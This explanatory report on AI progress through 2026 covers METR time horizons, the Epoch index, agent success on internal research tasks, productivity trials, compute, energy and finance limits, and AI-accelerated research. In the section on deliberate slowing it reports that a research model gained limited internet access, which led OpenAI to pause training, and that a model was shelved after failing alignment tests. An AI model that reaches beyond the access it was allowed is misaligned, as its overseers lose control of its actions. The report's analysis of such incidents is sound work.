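p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, then p is one half, whatever β is.

A model with a time horizon of one hour fails half the tasks that take a person an hour, so the horizon doesn't mean it can be trusted with an hour's work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon for 80% success was about five times shorter. A model with a one-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks and, since the curve is symmetrical, on 20% of five-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in the time a person needs, and the model itself may work for only a few minutes on a task that takes a person all day.

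In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace horizons grow roughly tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier doubling time of seven months. If the faster pace lasted another year, 27 hours would become about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. This calculation is not a forecast, and the trend may not continue.

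Some people who accepted the fast pace expected it to end. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an online post from early 2026, calculated tenfold yearly growth and predicted a return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on compute. Ord's argument is similar. The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

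### Why the numbers don't join up

A model's measured horizon depends heavily on the tasks used, so horizons from different task sets are not directly comparable. In January 2026 METR changed its task set and remeasured 14 models (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Although the models had not changed, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times as long on the new ones. The doubling time for horizons since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

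Comparing horizons from different task sets can also create a false impression of a slowdown. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours on the January task set, while November's figure of 27 hours comes from different tasks. Comparing the two directly would suggest that horizons only slightly more than doubled in nine months, a doubling time of nearly eight months, but the change of tasks makes that estimate unreliable. METR calculated its doubling time of 3.6 months by fitting a trend, not by comparing two headline figures.

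The individual horizons are also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's test was nearly saturated by then. When a model succeeds at almost every task, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is longer than most of the tasks in the set, so there is little data to constrain the fitted curve at that point. In January Cotra had guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March that already seemed much too low. The November figure of 27 hours looks close to the original guess, but METR had changed the tasks again, so the figure doesn't show whether the guess was good.

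Human timings are another weak point. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that would take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

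If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon is too, but the rate of growth stays the same. Only an error that changes with task length can distort that rate. One such error would arise if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises and the available data can't rule out. Those people's times would then be too short for the difficulty of the work, and the newest models would have longer horizons than METR reports. Estimated times that were too long would have the opposite effect. So the estimate of about 27 hours deserves much less confidence than the estimate that horizons double every few months.

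Even a perfectly measured horizon would depend on which people were timed. On real problems from METR's own software, used in the 2025 paper, hired programmers took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who normally maintained the code. Horizons are therefore more useful for comparing a model with a capable outsider than with an experienced employee.

The tasks also cover only part of what people do, since the original ones all involved software or research. When METR applied the same approach to other benchmarks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for operating a computer through its screen were dozens of times shorter, and self-driving improved much more slowly than software. The original 2025 paper also found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, which had less clear instructions or feedback.

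In its November update, METR tried some tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. By contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Models are getting better at the hard-to-score tasks too, but nobody has a time horizon for them that can be compared with 27 hours.

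### One scale for many tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index tries to get round saturation by combining dozens of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the S-curve again. A program searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores together.

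The method works because some models have taken several of the same tests. With a steepness of 1, as in the table at the start of this section, two tests are four units apart in difficulty if a model scores 50% on the easier one and 2% on the harder one. A later model that has taken only the harder test, and also scores 50%, is therefore four units more capable than the first. As old benchmarks saturate, harder ones can replace them without breaking the series, so the index is better suited to measuring change over several years than any single benchmark in it.

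Epoch AI set the index's units by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no natural zero, so these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Equal gains on the index also aren't necessarily equally useful, but the pace of gains can be compared. Those two models came out 14 months apart, in June 2024 and August 2025, so the index rose by about 17 points a year between them. On Anthropic's version of the index, OpenAI's models also gained about 17 points a year between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

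OpenAI's released models have roughly kept the faster pace they reached in 2024, whereas a plateau would have shown up as a falling rate. Whether there has been a second acceleration depends partly on which models one counts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found Anthropic's progress on the index has been about twice as fast since October 2025, but concedes that the case is much weaker without the company's unreleased models.

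The steady rise on the index and METR's tenfold yearly growth may reflect the same progress. METR's curve uses the logarithm of task length, so a fixed gain in capability multiplies the time horizon by a fixed amount. We can't tell from the shape of either chart how much more useful the models have become.

The index also has the weaknesses of the tests it combines. It rises when developers train their models towards popular benchmarks, and at the frontier it depends on the few tests that the best models haven't yet saturated. A single number can also hide large differences between models. Epoch AI rates GPT-6.2 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.2, but Mowshowitz reports that most users' reactions to Astra were negative. Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wants.

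## Does the progress carry over to real work?

A computer can check whether a model has proved a theorem, repaired a program or won a puzzle game. Few sceptics now deny that models have become far better at tasks like these. Their strongest remaining argument is that the gains are concentrated there. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score a model's work, and most jobs have no equivalent of a proof checker. Progress might therefore still reach a ceiling, but only in work that takes an experienced person to judge.

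Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They are discussing forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research. Most tests behind those forecasts use tasks with checkable answers, so good scores may make that automation look closer than it is.

The three researchers call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to repeat their tests with each new generation of models. They don't claim that open-ended work will stay out of reach.

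### Research without an answer key

Their main evidence is an experiment by Kapoor's team, which Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese article from the publisher of *Nature*, describes in detail. The team chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, one on how to control a chatbot's personality precisely and the other on how to detect faults in a certain type of neural network. It gave an AI system each paper's research question, let it do its own project and write its own paper, and then asked the original authors to grade the result. The system ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing for each project.

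The system handled the engineering surprisingly well. It ran hundreds of experiments in a few days without getting stuck, wrote a respectable literature review and caught some of its own fabrications. But the authors gave its papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It had settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't go back when a method failed. It reviewed its own work leniently and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little. It also left much of its time and computing budget unused.

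Two papers are a small sample, and graders who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Some experts thought that stricter control software would have prevented some of the mistakes. Still, the graders knew the problems better than most reviewers would. Ordinary peer review is less demanding, since one of three papers by an earlier system, Sakana AI's AI Scientist, had scored well enough for a conference to accept it.

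In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had described in a recent paper, which the models had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The frontier models' best attempts achieved 15% of the performance gains of the researchers' technique, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of processor time.

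This result complicates the argument about checkable answers, because a computer could measure the gains. The agents lacked an idea worth testing, yet in the same month OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts in which a model had found ideas good enough to settle open problems in mathematics. This may be because a model can work through a proof entirely in text, whereas testing an idea about training takes slow, expensive experiments whose results are often ambiguous.

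Models are also getting better at open-ended work, though from a low level. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but Newsroom America also reports that METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so for now the least certain part of the claim about a chasm is that it is growing.

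### Task horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Naam tried to measure the gap with data from work that employees had given to AI. Naam extrapolated METR-style time horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index, then compared them with the horizons that OpenAI's and Google's internal data imply. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios were 111 and 114 for *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI soon automates its own development.

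Another of Naam's charts uses the strongest model available on 1 September instead of matching models. The extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either forecast would predict.

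Naam's figure of twelve minutes is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's September announcement. *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the intern works under human direction, and Naam's figure requires success in four out of five attempts.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at what researchers asked, and sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

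OpenAI updated these figures in November with a revised method. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of two- to four-hour tasks that agents completed without intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development from end to end. AI is taking over some parts of the work, but people remain involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at the company still needed a human to steer or contribute.

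### Why 80% is so much harder than half

METR's curve, in which h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, reaches 80% at a task length of

t = h / 4^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, a fifth if β is 0.86, and a sixteenth if β is 0.5. METR found a ratio of a fifth in 2025.

A low β means a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty, so a model completes some very long tasks but also fails many short ones. Office work may well be like this. Moving a large program to a new library can take a person all day and still be routine, while a ten-minute change may depend on something two colleagues agreed on at lunch.

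OpenAI's figures have this shape. Fitting METR's curve through the two October percentages, using the midpoints of the time ranges (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a β of 0.66. The table shows the resulting horizons alongside METR's. METR's 80% horizon is estimated by assuming that it is still a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff tasks, March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
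| OpenAI staff tasks, October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| METR's checkable tasks, November 2026 | 27 hours | 5.4 hours |

The 80% figures for OpenAI are rough because they extend a curve from two points to tasks much shorter than either. Still, 16 minutes is reasonably close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies. METR's horizon is about 20 times as long as OpenAI's at 80% success and about 12 times as long at 50%, so the gap depends partly on which success rate one uses.

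The choice matters even more for the rate of growth. Between March and October, OpenAI's 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third. Even the 50% horizon doubled only every five months, whereas METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would have produced nearly fourfold growth. Naam is therefore probably right that agents are improving slowly at reliable, unattended work, but they have improved quickly at completing long tasks some of the time.

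If AI were improving at the same pace on staff tasks as on METR's tasks, a factor of 12 would amount to a delay of about 13 months. OpenAI's figures suggest that progress on staff tasks is somewhat slower, so the delay is growing. It can grow even if AI is improving rapidly on both kinds of task.

The figures may also understate the improvement. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, and it had reported in September that they were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. If people give an assistant harder work as it improves, its success rate will rise slowly or not at all.

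### Are the tasks alike?

The two sets of tasks differ in how easy they are to check, and they may also differ in whose working time they assume. METR times capable outsiders, who can take 5 to 18 times as long as people who already know the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume one of its own researchers, a task it rates at 16 minutes could count as 80 minutes to nearly five hours on METR's scale. That difference alone might explain much of Naam's ratio.

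An agent in a benchmark also gets complete instructions and no interruptions. At work, the person who assigned the task may forget to mention a requirement or think of a better approach halfway through. An agent that needs one correction during a six-hour task doesn't count as succeeding without intervention, even if it saves its user most of a day.

Naam lists three objections that critics raised. One is that some real tasks are impossible, perhaps because the agent lacks access to a system or because the idea was never going to work. This could matter a great deal at an 80% success rate. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80%. If more than 20% were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any task length, however capable it was.

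Another objection is that the capability index may be the wrong measure to convert into hours. Naam's long horizons are extrapolations, not METR's measurements. But METR's own figure of 27 hours also leaves a large gap, so this objection changes the ratio more than the conclusion.

The third is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies Naam studied. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this properly. Anthropic gave METR access to internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible in a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

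Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest capability update the day before Naam's piece, so it is not a reply to him. Naam credits METR with understanding the gap between benchmarks and messy work, and with trying to build tests that capture it. An earlier, harsher critique, *How to game the METR plot*, pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time. Most were cybersecurity challenges or machine learning exercises, which companies were already training their models to do, and solving one or two more could considerably lengthen a model's time horizon. METR has changed its tasks since then, but developers still have a strong incentive to train on similar ones.

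In OpenAI's results, agents did not always do better on work that is easier to check. From August to mid-October, they succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Code is usually easier to test than a judgement about whether a training run looks healthy. The coding tasks may have been harder for other reasons, such as being longer or requiring more knowledge of OpenAI's own systems.

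### When an unreliable agent is still worth using

OpenAI's researchers value their agents despite these success rates. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher would rather give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, than lose the agents. The researchers are not neutral judges, since their employer sells agents, and they did not actually have to give anything up. But their behavior also suggests that they find the agents useful. OpenAI reports that attendance fell at several teams' technical help sessions, and that one team stopped holding them.

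An agent that fails more than half the time can still save time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, an agent completes it 46% of the time, and checking the result takes 20 minutes. The person always spends the 20 minutes checking, and in 54% of cases must then do the task as well. The average is 117 minutes instead of 180, a saving of 35%. If checking takes two hours, the average rises to 217 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the agent.

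When a model's work is easy to check, developers can train it more easily, and users lose minutes rather than hours to its mistakes. Many open-ended tasks are hard to check, because the only way to judge a strategy memo or a research plan may be to think through the problem yourself.

### Choosing the better idea

Researchers spend much of their time deciding what to work on, but high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produced. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement directly by showing models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which one experienced researchers preferred. To make the labels more reliable, the study had these researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only the 92 pairs on which they felt strongly confident.

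Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. Guessing would score 50% on average, but with only 92 pairs, it would score between 40% and 60% in about 19 tests out of 20. Fable 5's result is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing.

Newer models did no better. Wang (2026) reran the test in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*. Astra scored below chance, and two other recent models scored near chance. Astra's low score may be partly bad luck, and the sample is too small to show that models have become worse. But the results show no sign of improvement during the months when models were solving famous problems in mathematics.

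The test may not have shown the models at their best. Fable 5 apparently reasoned only briefly and couldn't search the web, and the human researchers had about ten minutes per proposal. More fundamentally, Baig and colleagues measured agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which project will succeed. *TastyBench* instead used the rate at which papers gather citations after publication. Frontier models were quite bad at predicting this from summaries. Its creators suspect that citations are a flawed measure of quality, and a famous author or a fashionable topic can certainly attract them. A convincing test would require carrying out both projects in each pair and comparing the results, which would cost far more than asking for opinions.

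### Trials with people

Experiments that give AI to some people and withhold it from others measure what people get done, so they avoid the question of how to score a model. The best-known is a METR trial from early 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

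They took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. This gap between impression and measurement is a reason to be cautious about surveys like OpenAI's. The slowdown applied to people who could already do the work quickly and had high standards for the result, and for them checking a model's output is least likely to be worth the time.

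METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and reported on 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Developers from the earlier experiment now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, but neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part also held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

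This can badly distort a result. Suppose AI halves the time for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If developers withhold every task that AI speeds up, the experiment will find no benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some evidence of this pattern. The speed-up was 6% across all tasks but 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, so losing more of those tasks would lower the average.

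METR believes developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than its 2025 estimates suggest, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026). The original result remains sound for the tools and people it covered, but it is poor evidence about the agents of late 2026, which can work for hours while the programmer does something else.

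In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Laboratory work depends partly on manual skill and on noticing when something looks wrong, which beginners can't learn just by reading good instructions.

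A trial of this size can easily miss a moderate benefit. If half the people without AI had succeeded at a task, about 72% of those with AI would have had to succeed for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025.

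## What could still slow or stop progress?

AI could stop improving even if there were no problems with how it is trained. Fresh text is running short, and gains from reinforcement learning are getting more expensive. Developers also depend on computing power, electricity, investment and political permission, and a shortage of any of these could slow progress for years.

### Computing power

The computation used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, but growth in the largest training runs may already have slowed. The highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is 47 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, released three and a half years earlier, which works out to about threefold growth a year. However, about half the models in the database have no estimate, including many of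 the newest.

Few technologies have ever grown this fast. According to Epoch AI, mobile phone use only doubled each year when it was growing fastest, in the 1980s. Even so, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current growth in computing, investment, data and energy could continue until 2030.

After that it gets much harder, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains why. The leading companies have been able to grow faster than the supply of chips because they started with a small share of it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's working AI chips, measured by computing power. OpenAI's share was rising because its computing power grew about fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold. If two companies with a combined share of 20% kept growing at OpenAI's rate, they would have about 80% within five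 years.

From then on they could grow only as fast as the world's supply. To keep up fourfold growth, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even allowing for better chips. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027 and then doubled annually, it would be $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of the current output of the United States. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Meanwhile, the computing power added by new chips each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

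A smaller limit could take effect sooner. Developers have been making their longest training runs about 1.4 times as long each year, but a run longer than about nine months makes little economic sense, partly because a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach nine months around 2027. If nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would then fall from 4.3-fold to about threefold.

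None of this would stop progress. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would still add chips every year, each new generation would be better, and researchers would keep improving their methods. Kaplan credits such improvements with most of Anthropic's recent gains.

### Electricity and chips

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that they will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

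Doubling in five years means growth of about 16% a year, far slower than the leading AI companies have been growing. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's data centre capacity at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would reach 154 gigawatts by the end of 2029. The IEA's 1,000 terawatt-hours is an average of only 114 gigawatts for all the world's data centres combined. So either OpenAI's growth slows well before 2030 or the IEA's projection is much too low.

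More efficient chips will help. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40% a year. At that rate, the same electricity would power about five times as much computation after five years, but computation growing fourfold a year would increase about a thousandfold in that time.

The IEA reports delays in connecting data centres to the grid and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and developers will not build all of them. The largest sites also take years to finish. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Epoch AI estimates that Meta's much larger Hyperion site will take four to five years and open in late 2029 or 2030. A project that stalls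 today may therefore not cause a shortage of computing power until the end of the decade.

Users may notice the shortage of computing power before researchers do. By May 2026, renting an AI chip cost about 30% more than at the start of the year, and Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Chips better suited to running agents have eased the shortage somewhat. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

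### Money

AI companies pay for computing partly from revenue, which until recently was growing faster each year. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year.

Revenue growth has since slowed. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But its quarter-on-quarter growth fell from 144% to 47%, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Four quarters of 47% growth would still multiply revenue by 4.7. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, though OpenAI describes itself as "rapidly growing".

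The companies are planning their spending on the assumption that growth will continue. Anthropic has about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. If revenue tripled in each of the next two years, the commitments would equal about a year and a half of revenue at the new rate. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned, and investors have to supply the difference.

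Investors became more nervous in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, which is heavy in technology shares, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. In December, 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip makers' shares had lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

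A fall in share prices makes it more expensive to raise money, whether or not economists are right to call this a bubble. The large cloud companies that build the data centres already spend most of their operating profits on AI, so they can't easily pay for much faster growth without raising money.

If funding ran out and models then improved more slowly, that would show only that progress costs money. At a technical ceiling, models would hardly improve even if companies kept spending more. The two can be connected, since investors may leave because each improvement costs too much. To tell them apart, we would have to measure how much capability a given amount of computing produces. If it produces as much as before, the method still works but has less funding.

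### Slowing down on purpose

Some people inside AI companies want development to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of these companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag, though there was no formal agreement to slow down. According to Siegler, the companies might also have self-interested motives: shutting out competitors, reining in their spending before going public, or hiding that they had run out of computing capacity.

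OpenAI twice paused some of its training. In August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's own account, reports that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In September it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because the model fell short in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Somebody looking only at a chart of OpenAI's releases might have taken the gap for a plateau, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November and set new records.

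These pauses were short. METR's time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, so 11 days is about a tenth of the doubling time. The mandatory waits that have been proposed would have a larger effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If such models would otherwise appear every six months, a 90-day wait each time would lengthen the cycle to at most nine months, because people could keep working during the wait.

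Amodei opposes a general pause but wants governments to be able to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and it was not law as of 4 December.

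### AI that speeds up AI research

Companies also use AI to improve AI, which could make up for some of these limits. The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though outsiders can't check most of the key evidence because of Anthropic's redactions.

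Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate was 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, which would mean that AI's help alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

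AP (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's estimate covers only benchmark scores, and METR doesn't know how closely these track broader abilities. METR also found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

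In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, even though AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt. But in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

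Here the term means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, though it usually suggests a machine redesigning itself. Both statements can be true if progress would have slowed without that help. Kavukcuoglu may also be describing more recent work than the report covered. For now, the October report deserves more weight because it compares measured rates.

### The slowest step sets the pace

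Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 spent on programming and analysis and 20 spent waiting for experiments to run. If AI does the programming and analysis ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days. At 100 times as fast, it takes just under 21. Even if that work took no time, the experiments would still take 20 days, so the whole project could go at most five times as fast.

In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

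1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of work that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Economists have made similar arguments since the 1960s, when William Baumol observed that the sectors hardest to improve can hold back a whole economy. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* applies this to research. It cites Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who argue that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". It also cites the economist Matt Clancy, who compares invention to a class project where nobody may leave until everyone has finished.

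A bottleneck limits how much faster research can go, but it doesn't stop research. People can also work around one. When experiments are slow, for example, they can think harder about which ones to run. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used figures from Anthropic to test how strict the bottleneck is. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If they used to spend half their time programming, and each project still needs as much of their other work, then even instant programming would let them complete only twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore rules out a strict bottleneck, provided the extra code is useful.

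Kwa then used a standard economic formula in which more of one kind of work can partly make up for a lack of another. It multiplies the researchers' output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so the overall pace would rise less, by a factor of perhaps 1.8. The amount of code is the weak point in this estimate, because AI may write more lines for the same job, or programs nobody would otherwise have bothered with. Kwa discusses both possibilities and still thinks output has probably more than doubled, but others at METR disagree.

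Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's twofold estimate and works backwards:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. Training compute has not sped up, so methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times allowing for uncertainty.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
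3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up in researchers' work may now have to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which seems to support this, but programmers in METR's early trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The table gives another reason for doubt. If strict bottlenecks applied, work could speed up tenfold only if at most a tenth of it still went at the old pace, yet OpenAI's agents still need help with most tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic may be well ahead, or METR's twofold estimate may be too high.

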